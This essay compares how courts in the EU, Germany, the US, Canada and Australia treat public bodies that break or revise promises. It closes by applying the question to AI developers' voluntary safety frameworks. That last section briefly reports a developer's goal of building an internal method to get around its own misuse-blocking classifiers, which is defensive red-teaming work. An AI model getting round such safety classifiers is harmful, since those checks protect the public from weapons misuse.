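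The Court rejected this. Competition policy would not work if companies could calculate the fine for a cartel in advance and rely on it staying the same, so they have to allow for the possibility that fines will go up. But the judges also held that the Commission had restricted its own freedom by publishing the guidelines. Although the guidelines are rules of practice and not law, the Commission may not depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. If it does, it may breach that principle or the protection of legitimate expectations. The European Court of Justice has said the same about the Commission's guidelines on state aid, the subsidies that governments give to businesses.

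This is close to the English principle in *Lumba* that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. In both systems the body can still replace the policy. Published guidelines protect people by requiring officials to treat them like everyone else while the guidelines last, and to explain any exception.

### A withdrawn proposal

EU judges have also dealt with an institution that withdrew an offer to other institutions. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt it. The European Court of Justice's *Council v Commission* (2015) concerned a proposal on financial assistance for non-EU countries with balance-of-payments problems. Parliament and the Council had to pass a separate law for each aid package. In July 2011 the Commission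 proposed general rules under which it would approve each package itself, mainly to save time.

Parliament and the Council both wanted more control. By early 2013 they had agreed to keep the separate laws, which defeated most of the proposal's purpose. The Commission's representative warned them in February, and again in April, that it might withdraw the proposal. On 6 May the Council's side asked the Commission to reconsider because an agreement looked very close. Two days later the Commission withdrew the proposal by letter, citing the treaty article it was using but giving no reasons. The Council sued, supported by ten member states.

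The judges held that the Commission must tell Parliament and the Council its grounds for withdrawing a proposal, because withdrawal stops them from legislating. They rejected the Commission's argument that withdrawal was an internal procedural step for which it owed no reasons. If Parliament or the Council challenges the withdrawal, the Commission must support its grounds with "cogent evidence or arguments". It may not use withdrawal as a general veto over amendments it dislikes, but it may withdraw a proposal if the amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose and it has first considered why Parliament and the Council want them.

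The Commission still won the case. Its officials had explained the objection at four meetings between February and April 2013, and the Court held that this was enough, even though the letter did not mention it. On the substance, the Court agreed that a law meant to end slow case-by-case decisions would make little sense if it kept them.

Commenting on the judgment, Peers (2015) remarks that it seems very easy for the Commission to justify a withdrawal if it only has to mention its intentions at a negotiating meeting. He also notes that the Court was approving informal ways of making EU law. The ruling is sensible with respect to the Council, because its negotiators had already heard the reasons a letter would have repeated. But these meetings are private, and a citizen or a government hoping for assistance could not have learned from the letter of 8 May why the proposal was withdrawn.

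Before he sued, PB had an opinion from a committee that did not make the decision, and he would have had to guess that the board agreed with it. In the Council's case, the Commission itself told the Council what it objected to and what it might do about it.

The Commission later accepted a clearer obligation. *The Commission's power to withdraw legislative proposals and its parliamentarisation* notes that the institutions soon added provisions on withdrawal to their agreement on better law-making. In the 2016 version, the Commission commits to giving reasons and consulting the other institutions when it intends to withdraw a proposal.

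### The unions and the Commission's communications

*EPSU* involved both the duty to give reasons and a claim based on the Commission's own published statements. On social policy, the Commission must consult unions and employers before it proposes a law. They may then negotiate an agreement and ask the Commission to propose that the Council turn it into EU law. In April 2015 the Commission asked them whether workers' rights to information and consultation should extend to civil servants. Unions and employers in central government signed an agreement that December and asked for a proposal in February 2016. The Commission refused two years later.

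The Commission gave three reasons. National governments are responsible for their central administrations, many member states already had rules on consulting civil servants, and the agreement would have protected more people in some countries than in others because some states are more centralised. The European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU) argued that these reasons were wrong, insufficient and different from those the Commission had relied on during the earlier discussions. The Court found them sufficient because the unions knew the background and had understood the reasons well enough to contest each one.

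EPSU, the union federation, then argued that the Commission had bound itself through its published communications on social policy, which described how it examines agreements of this kind. EPSU read them as a commitment to check only certain things, such as whether the signatories were representative and whether the agreement was lawful. It said it had a legitimate expectation that the Commission would keep to this and would carry out an impact assessment before deciding.

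The judges repeated the principle from *Dansk Rørindustri* that an institution restricts its discretion when it publishes rules about how it will act. But they would not apply it to this power without an "explicit and unequivocal commitment", and they found none in the communications. The treaty gives the Commission the power to decide whether a proposal is in the EU's general interest, as part of the balance between the institutions. A court should not lightly conclude that the Commission has given up that power. English judges are similarly reluctant to let a promise restrict a government on broad policy, but they usually consider this when deciding whether the government may break the promise, not whether it made one.

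The unions had a stronger complaint about the impact assessment. They said that the Commission had announced one in its letters, never completed it and did not explain why. If so, the Commission changed course on something specific, which is when an explanation would be useful. The Court did not decide the point. No rule required an assessment, and the unions could not base a legitimate expectation on the letters on appeal because they had not done so in the General Court. The case therefore offers little guidance on a body that tells particular people it will take a particular step and then drops it without explanation.

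### Precise assurances and prudent traders

To enforce an expectation against an EU institution, a person normally has to show that an authorised and reliable source gave a precise, unconditional and consistent assurance. A promise to act "where possible" is not unconditional, and one official's assurance is not consistent if a colleague contradicted it. An assurance that conflicts with EU law does not count either. So far these requirements resemble Lord Justice Bingham's test of a clear and unqualified promise.

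EU judges then ask whether a prudent and alert trader could have foreseen the change. If so, the claim fails, even if the claimant did not foresee it. English judges look mainly at how the audience would have understood the words, while the EU test also takes account of the circumstances, such as a market in crisis or an investigation the Commission had already opened. The pipe manufacturers in *Dansk Rørindustri* would have failed this test, since anyone who runs a cartel can foresee that fines may rise. Finally, an overriding public interest can defeat a valid expectation.

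The best-known successful claim came from J. Mulder, a Dutch dairy farmer. In the 1970s the European Community produced more milk than it could sell, so it paid farmers to stop. Mulder took the money and agreed not to sell milk for five years from October 1979. In 1984, before the five years were up, the Community introduced quotas based on what each farmer had produced in an earlier year, with a heavy levy on any milk above the quota. The Netherlands used 1983, when Mulder had produced nothing, so he had no quota and could not profitably return to dairy farming.

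The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court 28 April 1988* (1988), known as *Mulder*, went in the farmer's favour. The judges accepted that a farmer who stops producing for some years cannot expect the same market rules when he returns, and that he is subject to any quotas that apply to everyone. But the Community had encouraged him to stop, for a limited time and in the general interest, so he could expect not to face a restriction that hit him precisely because he had accepted its offer. In November 1988, the House of Commons heard that the quota rules were unlawful because they made no provision for producers who meant to return after the four or five years (Hansard, 1988). The European Court of Justice later confirmed that the original rules had lacked any such provision.

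Nobody had given Mulder an explicit assurance about quotas, which did not exist when he signed up. The Court derived his expectation from the scheme itself, because a temporary break implies that the farmer may come back. His position was much like that of the patients at Newcourt, who also gave something up because a public authority asked them to. A modern EU court might be stricter about requiring a precise assurance, but asking people to give up something specific for a set period comes close to giving them one.

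Mulder had won the right to a fair share of the market, but the European Court of Justice did not say how large it should be. In 1989 the Council gave the returning farmers quotas of 60% of their earlier production. In 1990 the Court struck down this limit as well, because it was a much larger cut than other farmers had faced. The farmers also claimed damages, which the Court awarded in 1992 for the years when they had no quota at all, but not for the loss caused by the 60% limit. It reasoned that the legislature had at least considered the farmers' situation when it set the limit. The legislature had taken account of a higher public interest by weighing the farmers' interests against those of other producers and the fragile stability of the milk market. The farmers therefore received no compensation for the unlawful cut, because the standard for damages was higher than the standard for striking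 down the rule.

Farmers who had never left the market were less successful in *Irish Farmers Association and others v Minister for Agriculture, Food and Forestry* (1997). The Community had temporarily suspended part of every farmer's milk quota, then abolished that part without compensation. The European Court of Justice found no breach of legitimate expectations. The word "temporary" could have led farmers to hope that the quota would come back, but it had not induced them to do anything. The milk market had also needed repeated adjustments, so a prudent farmer would not have counted on the quota's return.

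### Time to adjust

Sometimes an institution may end an arrangement but has to end it more slowly. *Forum 187*, decided by the Court of Justice in June 2006, concerned Belgium's special tax treatment of coordination centres, companies that provide financial and administrative services to other members of a multinational group. Belgium set up the regime in 1982 by Royal Decree No 187. It authorised each centre for ten years and could renew the authorisation. The Commission examined the regime in 1984 and 1987 and concluded that it was not state aid.

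In February 2003 the Commission changed its view and decided that the regime was state aid, that it was incompatible with the common market and that Belgium had to end it. Centres could keep their tax treatment until their current authorisation expired, or until the end of 2010 at the latest, but none could renew. A centre that had renewed in 2000 therefore had years to reorganise, while one whose ten years ended in the spring of 2003 had almost no time.

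Belgium and Forum 187, an association representing the centres, challenged the decision. The Court upheld the Commission's new view of the tax regime, so the centres could not claim another ten years. But the Commission had twice told Belgium that the regime was lawful, so centres whose authorisation was about to end had reason to think that EU law would not prevent a renewal. They could legitimately expect a reasonable period to adapt. The Court annulled the decision only insofar as it lacked transitional measures for centres that were waiting for a renewal or whose authorisation expired at the time of the decision or soon afterwards.

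The Commission could have refused even this if an overriding public interest required the regime to end at once. That would have been hard to argue, since the Commission was letting other centres use the same regime until 2010.

A transitional period suits this kind of dispute because it leaves the new policy in place. The judges did not have to decide whether the centres' investments outweighed fair competition in Europe, a much larger question than how long a company needs to reorganise its finances. A transitional period also costs the public less than keeping the promise. But extra time only helps people who can use it. A multinational group can move its finance department to another country in a year or two, but a patient who expected to spend the rest of her life in one home would still lose it when the extra year ended.

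The claimants in *Bhatt Murphy*, who wanted a gentler transition when the Home Secretary abolished a compensation scheme with immediate effect, probably would not have done better under EU law. No official had told them that the scheme was secure, whereas the Commission had approved the Belgian regime twice.

### Germany's written assurance

German law goes furthest towards enforcing the promised result, at least for one kind of promise. It starts from the protection of trust, the principle to which Forsyth traced the English doctrine. In a Berlin case from 1956, a widow had left East Germany because the West Berlin authorities had assured her that she would receive a widow's pension. They paid her for a time and then discovered that she did not meet the legal conditions. The court would not let them withdraw the pension, because she had given up her home in reliance on their assurance, and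 it gave her trust more weight than their duty to apply the law correctly.

Parliament later wrote rules about this into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1976. Section 38 covers written assurances, in which an authority promises to issue or not issue a particular administrative act. An administrative act is a formal decision on an individual case, such as a building permit. If the competent authority promises a permit in writing, it is bound, and a court can order it to issue the permit. The citizen does not have to show that he relied on the promise or that breaking it would be an abuse of power.

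The section also protects people who might lose out. If the law requires the authority to hear a neighbour or involve another public body before granting the permit, it must do so before giving the assurance. English courts have no equivalent rule, and they often have to weigh a promise against the interests of people nobody consulted when it was made.

In Germany, an unlawful assurance can still have legal effect. The authority can withdraw it, but only under the rules for withdrawing unlawful decisions, which take the citizen's trust into account. Depending on the case, the authority may have to compensate the citizen for losses caused by relying on the assurance. In England, by contrast, a promise that conflicts with a statutory duty generally cannot be enforced.

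Under the third paragraph of section 38, an assurance automatically stops binding the authority if the facts or the law change so much that the authority would not have given the assurance had it known of the change, or could not lawfully have done so. If a council promises a permit for a house beside a river, and new surveys show that the land will flood, the owner cannot insist on the permit. Section 38 does not itself entitle him to compensation for the plans he has paid for.

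This limit makes it safer for officials to give firm promises, because they know they won't be held to them in circumstances nobody foresaw. It also places the risk of such changes on the citizen. The limit is hard to apply, because a court has to decide what the authority would have done years earlier if it had known the future, and the authority will naturally say that it would have refused. A health authority that had promised a home and then lost part of its budget would surely argue this. But the limit applies only when the facts or the law have changed, so officials who merely change their minds about the same facts remain bound.

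The Home Office would also have lost to HI on that point in Germany, because neither the evidence nor the policy had changed. But HI might have had trouble with the form of the assurance, because his solicitors got their clearest answer by telephone.

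## The United States, Canada and Australia: changing course despite a promise

A US federal agency that has promised a permit in writing can usually go back on the promise because its leaders now prefer another policy, as long as they admit the change and explain it. A German authority must normally keep such a promise unless the facts or the law have changed. US law also has no general counterpart to *Coughlan*, in which English judges weighed a promised benefit against the reasons for withdrawing it. People can ask a US court to apply estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement on which another person has relied, but this almost never works against the federal government. Otherwise, they have to challenge the agency's reasons, and if they succeed they usually get only a new decision.

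### Estoppel and public money

In March 1945 some farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had already been sown with winter wheat. The agents said the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application. In July drought destroyed most of the wheat, and the corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded spring wheat reseeded on winter wheat land. It had published those regulations in February in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but the farmers did not know about them.

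An Idaho jury found for the farmers, and the state's highest court agreed, because an agent's knowledge would have bound a private insurer. The US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Justice Frankfurter accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the agents. But he wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding his authority, even if the official does not realise it. He quoted an earlier remark that "Men must turn square corners when they deal with the Government", and said judges had to respect the conditions that Congress had let the corporation set for paying out public money.

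Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that farmers read the Federal Register. He said a farmer who studied every issue would never have time to plant any crops to insure. He saw no reason why the square corners should be "a one-way street". About forty years later Lord Justice Bingham used the same image in *MFK Underwriting*, but in the Revenue's favour.

Charles Richmond lost for a similar reason in the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). He had been a Navy welder in San Diego, received a disability pension for poor eyesight, and then drove a school bus part-time. Until 1982, a pensioner lost this benefit if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay in two successive years. Congress then reduced the period to one year. In 1986 Richmond was offered overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist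 described the old rule and gave him an official form that also stated it. Richmond took the extra work, earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

An appeals court ordered the government to pay. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised the payment by law, and the pension statute excluded Richmond. Justice Kennedy reasoned that if officials' mistaken statements could bind the Treasury, an administration that disliked a new limit on benefits could evade it by telling people the limit did not apply to them. He added that Congress can help people who have relied on bad advice. It had recently passed a law to protect people who miss out on social security because an official misinformed them.

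Kennedy also doubted that estoppel would make officials more careful. He predicted "not more reliable advice, but less advice", because agencies would restrict what their staff could say. This would most hurt people who could not afford a lawyer.

The Supreme Court refused the government's request for a rule that estoppel can never be used against it. The Court left open whether a claim that does not involve Treasury money might succeed in extreme circumstances. In earlier opinions, it had suggested that "affirmative misconduct" by an official might be enough, without explaining what that meant. Lower courts had then looked for cases in which to apply estoppel against the government, but the Supreme Court had reversed every such finding it reviewed.

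Neither Richmond nor the Idaho farmers would have done much better in England, where courts do not enforce promises that conflict with a statutory duty. The countries differ more when an agency has a choice, as the health authority had in *Coughlan*. Justice White drew this distinction in *Richmond*, where he saw a great difference between stopping the government from using a lawful discretion against someone and making it violate a statute. English judges built a doctrine for cases where the body has a choice, while American judges mainly examine the agency's explanation.

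### What an agency must explain

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2009) established how this test applies when an agency changes its policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts. For years it had indicated that it would not act against a single swear word used for emphasis. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at an awards ceremony, it decided that one such word could be indecent. It later applied this view to two Fox programmes from 2002 and 2003 but fined no one.

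An appeals court had wanted the FCC to explain why its original reasons were no longer decisive, and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the law did not require this much. An agency must normally show that it knows it is changing its position. The new policy must be lawful, and there must be good reasons for it. The agency must also believe that the new policy is better, but its deliberate change of policy is enough to show that, and it does not have to persuade a judge that the new policy is better.

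An agency has to explain a change of policy more fully when the new policy depends on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have seriously relied on the old one. An agency that ignores either matter acts arbitrarily.

The FCC passed this test. It openly said that its earlier rulings were "no longer good law". It thought that a swear word offends because of its literal meaning, even when the speaker uses it for emphasis, and that new technology made bleeping easier. It had no data on harm to children, but Justice Scalia said that nobody could run a long study that exposed some children to indecency and protected the others.

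Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that an agency should also have to explain why it changed its policy. His view has some appeal, because there are often good reasons for and against a policy, and an agency could otherwise switch back and forth after each election. But the majority's rule lets the agency choose between two reasonable policies. In 2012 the Court set aside the findings against the broadcasters on the separate ground that the FCC had not given them fair notice of the new policy before the broadcasts.

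### Reliance on a policy that promised nothing

The best-known failure to consider reliance came when the Department of Homeland Security decided to end Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). Under this programme, which began in 2012, the department put off deporting certain people who had come to the United States illegally as children and let them work, for renewable periods of two years. In September 2017, when about 700,000 people were taking part, the department announced that it would end the programme because the Attorney General considered it unlawful.

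In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the department had acted arbitrarily. The Attorney General had objected to the work permits and other benefits that came with the programme, but the department had not considered removing them while keeping the protection from deportation. It had also ignored the people who had enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes because of the programme. Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, stresses in the Notice & Comment blog post *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that the department should have considered how to end the programme, for example by phasing it out over a longer period, as well as whether to end it.

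The government reasonably answered that the 2012 memorandum expressly conferred no rights and offered only two years at a time. Chief Justice Roberts replied that these limits might weaken people's reliance, but that the department had to consider the matter itself. US law is more generous here than English law. An English court would probably have found no clear promise to continue the programme and dismissed the case on that ground, as in *Bhatt Murphy*.

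The department had issued a fuller explanation in 2018, after people sued. The judges refused to consider the added reasons, much as the EU's Court of Justice did in *PB v SRB*. The department could have tried again with a new decision, but the programme was still running when a new president took office in January 2021 and kept it. A ruling that only requires a better explanation can therefore decide the outcome if an election comes before a new decision.

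### The e-cigarette applications

In April 2025, the Supreme Court named these principles the change-in-position doctrine in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. Under the doctrine, a court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency met the requirements from the Fox case.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, and more than 500 companies had sought approval for over 6.5 million of them. Two makers of flavoured liquids complained that the FDA had not done what it told them it would. At a public meeting in 2018, it had said on a slide that it required "no specific studies". In 2021 it rejected their applications because they lacked a randomised trial, a study following the same users over time, or other equally robust evidence.

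The judges ruled unanimously that this was not a change. The FDA had discussed what evidence might be persuasive, but its guidance was "largely noncommittal" and never set a minimum. The companies might have expected an easier test based on their impression of the guidance, but that was not enough. The English farmers who wanted a consultation on inheritance tax lost for a similar reason.

The companies also had an internal FDA memorandum from July 2021, which called the absence of a trial or long-running study a "fatal flaw". The FDA had replaced this memorandum the following month and then withdrawn the replacement, and it told the Supreme Court that it had relied on neither document. The Court presumed this was true because the companies had no strong evidence of bad faith. It thereby placed a lot of trust in an agency whose officials had written down a stricter test than the public one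 shortly before the rejections.

The companies' best complaint was about their marketing plans, which described how they would keep their products away from children. The FDA had called these plans "critical" and then decided not to assess them "for the sake of efficiency". In the Supreme Court, it did not dispute that this was a mistake, but argued that the mistake made no difference because it had rejected other companies' products after reading similar plans. The judges told the appeals court to reconsider that argument under a less demanding standard than it had used, so the companies could still lose on this point.

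Two other parts of the judgment limit what people can expect from official statements. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the doctrine applies to guidance that does not legally bind the agency, and agencies often use such guidance to say how they will behave. The judges also held, in a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

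*Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to a law school textbook by Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), covers selected recent cases. The latest Supreme Court ruling it includes on the subject is *Wages and White Lion*, which they think puts an old rule against unexplained changes into a more formal test. Lower courts still enforce the rule. In June 2026, a federal court in Washington ruled against the tax authorities for withdrawing settled guidance on clean energy credits with little explanation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* (2026). Taxpayers had arranged projects, loans and contracts around the guidance.

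But an agency may be able to avoid the rule by claiming that the law never allowed its old policy. In a case about whether the tax authorities could share people's addresses with immigration officers, a federal appeals court said that an agency need not explain a new reading of a statute if the statute clearly requires that reading, and that sending the decision back would be "a useless formality". Almendares (2026), in *We Were Wrong All Along*, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, is trying to rescind a longstanding rule on shareholder proposals by claiming it never had the authority to make it. If judges agree with an agency about the statute, people who relied on the old rule may have little to argue. Notice & Comment points out that the agency must still consider those people when it has a choice about how to make the change, as in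 *Regents*.

The remedy may also become narrower. Courts have usually set aside federal regulations for everyone. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges have this power. If they do not, a successful challenge to a change of policy might protect only the people who brought it.

### Rules that are still in force

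An agency that is free to change a regulation must still follow it until it does. This principle is named after Joseph Accardi, an Italian-born man whom the government wanted to deport. He applied to have his deportation suspended, and the regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to decide the matter using its own judgment. Before the board ruled against him, the Attorney General had circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, and Accardi claimed that his name was on it.

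In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations remained in force, although he could have amended them. Accardi won a chance to prove that the Attorney General had dictated the decision, but he failed, and in 1955 the Court upheld the finding that the board members had made up their own minds.

The Accardi rule is narrower than the English principle in *Lumba*, which covers published policies as well as binding regulations. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), an official wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a social security benefit. Under the agency's staff manual, he should also have advised her to apply in writing, but he did not. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force, so his failure to follow it did not help her. An agency can therefore choose how firmly to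 bind itself by putting a commitment in a regulation or leaving it in a manual.

### Canada and Australia

Canadian courts enforce promises about procedure but not promises of a result. In *Agraira* (2013), a Libyan man whom officials considered inadmissible on security grounds asked a minister to let him stay in the national interest. The Supreme Court of Canada held that published guidelines on such requests were clear enough to create a legitimate expectation that the minister would follow their procedure. The man still lost, because the minister had followed it. The court also repeated that the doctrine cannot create substantive rights.

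In *Vavilov* (2019), the same court gave past practice more weight. A Canadian decision-maker who departs from a longstanding practice must give reasons that justify the departure, or a court will find the decision unreasonable. People's legitimate expectations help determine what those reasons must address. The US rule is similar, though Canadian judges ask more directly whether the explanation justifies the decision to the person it affects.

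The High Court of Australia went further in *Lam* (2003). The immigration department was considering whether to cancel the visa of a Vietnamese man convicted of a drug offence. It wrote to ask him how to contact the woman caring for his children, so that it could assess his relationship with them. He supplied her details, but the department never contacted her, and the minister cancelled the visa. The judges found no unfairness because the letter had not led him to leave anything out of his case, whereas in *Ng Yuen Shiu* the promise of a fair hearing was enough by itself.

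Two of the Australian judges also rejected the reasoning in *Coughlan*, because Australia's constitution separates judicial from executive power more strictly and leaves the merits of a decision to the executive. Other judges doubted that the phrase "legitimate expectation" was useful. In 2015 three judges of the same court called it unnecessary and unhelpful, since the question is what a fair procedure requires.

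### One promise in two countries

Suppose a public agency manages a stretch of coast and wants to protect a seal colony. It asks six mussel growers to move to the next bay and promises each by letter that it will renew their yearly permits there for 15 years. The statute lets the agency decide whether to renew permits, and the letters are not contracts. One grower borrows money and moves her ropes and rafts. Five years later, new managers decide the bay would be better used for sailing and refuse to renew her permit.

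In England she has a strong claim. The agency made a clear promise to a few people for its own purposes, and she relied on it to her detriment. The agency must prove that a public interest justifies breaking the promise, and a judge can ask whether the sailors could use another part of the bay or wait until the 15 years are up. If the new managers simply prefer sailing, she will probably win. The judge would most likely quash the refusal and tell the agency to take proper account of the promise, and might order it to renew the permit if the case is clear enough.

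In the United States she could try estoppel. *Richmond* does not rule it out, because she is not asking for Treasury money, but an honest change of mind is unlikely to count as affirmative misconduct. She would do better to challenge the agency's explanation for its refusal. If the refusal did not mention the letter or her loan, a court would probably set it aside. The agency could then refuse again, this time acknowledging the promise, considering whether to give her two more years to find another site, and explaining why it thinks sailing matters more. A judge who found the new refusal unfair would still probably have to uphold it.

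Someone relying on a US government promise would be better off with a contract. In *Winstar* (1996), the US Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking agreements with firms that had taken over failing savings institutions on the understanding that they could use favourable accounting rules. The government could change the rules, but it had to pay damages. US law therefore binds the government to some promises, provided both sides understood them as a bargain.

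### Which country has the better rule

One argument for the US position is that elected representatives decide how to spend public money, and a court that enforces an official's promise may override their decision. This is a good reason not to pay Richmond, but it does not apply to the mussel grower, whose permit the agency has the power to renew. Cost still matters in cases like *Coughlan*, but English judges can weigh it against the promise.

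Accountability is a better argument. People vote for a new government because they want different policies, and outgoing officials should not be able to prevent that by writing letters. If a government only has to explain its changes, the decision stays with people whom voters can remove, and voters learn the reasons for it. The English answer is that courts already review macro-political decisions lightly, and that a government can usually carry out its programme while keeping its word to six growers. Voters are also unlikely to punish ministers for breaking a promise to six people, so those six need a court's protection more.

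Finally, agencies need to learn from new evidence. The FDA first concentrated on e-cigarettes with cartridges, then found that young people were moving to flavoured disposable ones. A regulator that has to defend every old statement may respond too slowly or, as Justice Kennedy feared, say less in the first place. English courts consider new evidence when they apply proportionality. They are much less tolerant of officials who look at the same evidence and reach a different view, which is why the Home Office lost to HI.

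American agencies have more freedom to do this, and sometimes the second view will be the right one. But the mussel grower still has to repay her loan. If her permit conflicts with a better use of the bay, the agency could pay her to move again. It would then have to consider whether sailing is worth the cost of moving her.

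## AI safety commitments and the rules for revising them

An AI developer usually makes its safety promises to the world at large, in a document that it wrote voluntarily and can rewrite, so if it weakens a promise, nobody holds a letter like the mussel grower's. The most important of these documents are safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on these frameworks.

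### Promises, conditions and aims

A single framework usually mixes statements of very different strength. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is firmest about the company's own procedures. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, to keep a named official in charge of the policy, and to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These promises don't depend on what other companies do, and anyone can check whether a report has been published.

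Anthropic is nearly as firm about the protections it already has against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges with the model, and security controls against theft. "Specifics may change, but we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time," it writes. It reasonably limits this promise to maintaining the measures, which it controls, and does not promise that they will always work, because attackers keep adapting.

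Other promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If instead every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and will delay its own work until it can. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

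Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. Outsiders will usually know even less, so they would struggle to show that the company had broken its promise.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI uses a condition of this kind to limit a promise rather than to trigger one. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with what it calls High capability, in biology for example. OpenAI may relax this requirement if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirement would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

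Google DeepMind's commitments are vaguer. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets out capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm and the mitigations that should go with them. It treats some of those mitigations as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. It is hard to tell which of them Google DeepMind would adopt alone.

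Anthropic keeps its aims in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reproduces one of these goals, which was to build an internal method for getting around the company's own classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic wrote that it "will establish" the method, and then that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding.

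Someone who read only the first of those statements would take it for a promise. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, so there was no need to argue about what the statements meant.

### How developers reserve the right to change their minds

Anthropic can amend its policy without asking anyone outside its own governance. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. It does not promise to give notice, consult the public or give reasons for the change, though it has usually given reasons.

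Anthropic has used this power often. The contents page of version 3.4, the latest known version, lists four sets of amendments between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on what changed, including the thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. These thresholds determine when the stronger safeguards apply, so changing one can alter a promise without changing the promise's wording.

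Anthropic makes most changes easy to trace by publishing a marked-up comparison with the previous version. Its list of versions shows no such comparison for version 3.0, the most extensive revision.

Anthropic accepts one limit on its reasons for a change, and that limit applies only to the roadmap. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it cannot achieve it. The rule is useful because the temptation to weaken a goal is strongest when the deadline is close. But "strive" commits the company only to trying, and the company itself decides whether it failed to reach a goal or learned that the goal was wrong.

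OpenAI's conditions for relaxing a safeguard are stricter than Anthropic's amendment clause, because OpenAI has to announce the change and justify it by comparison with a competitor. However, those conditions do not bind OpenAI when it rewrites the framework itself, and all these companies say they expect to revise their frameworks. They have good reason to allow revision. In 2024, Anthropic found that some tests it had fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious, so it replaced them with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. If Anthropic had been unable to amend its framework, it would have had to keep using tests it no longer believed in.

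### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best-known revision of a safety framework is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund recount that the company used to call the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safety measures kept the risks acceptably low. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

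The promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote in the policy set out a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government.

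Version 3.0 removed the promise and divided the old safeguards into two groups. Anthropic will carry out the first group, mostly protections it already had, plus reports and research projects, whatever its competitors do. The rest became recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also dropped a commitment that, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, it would make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

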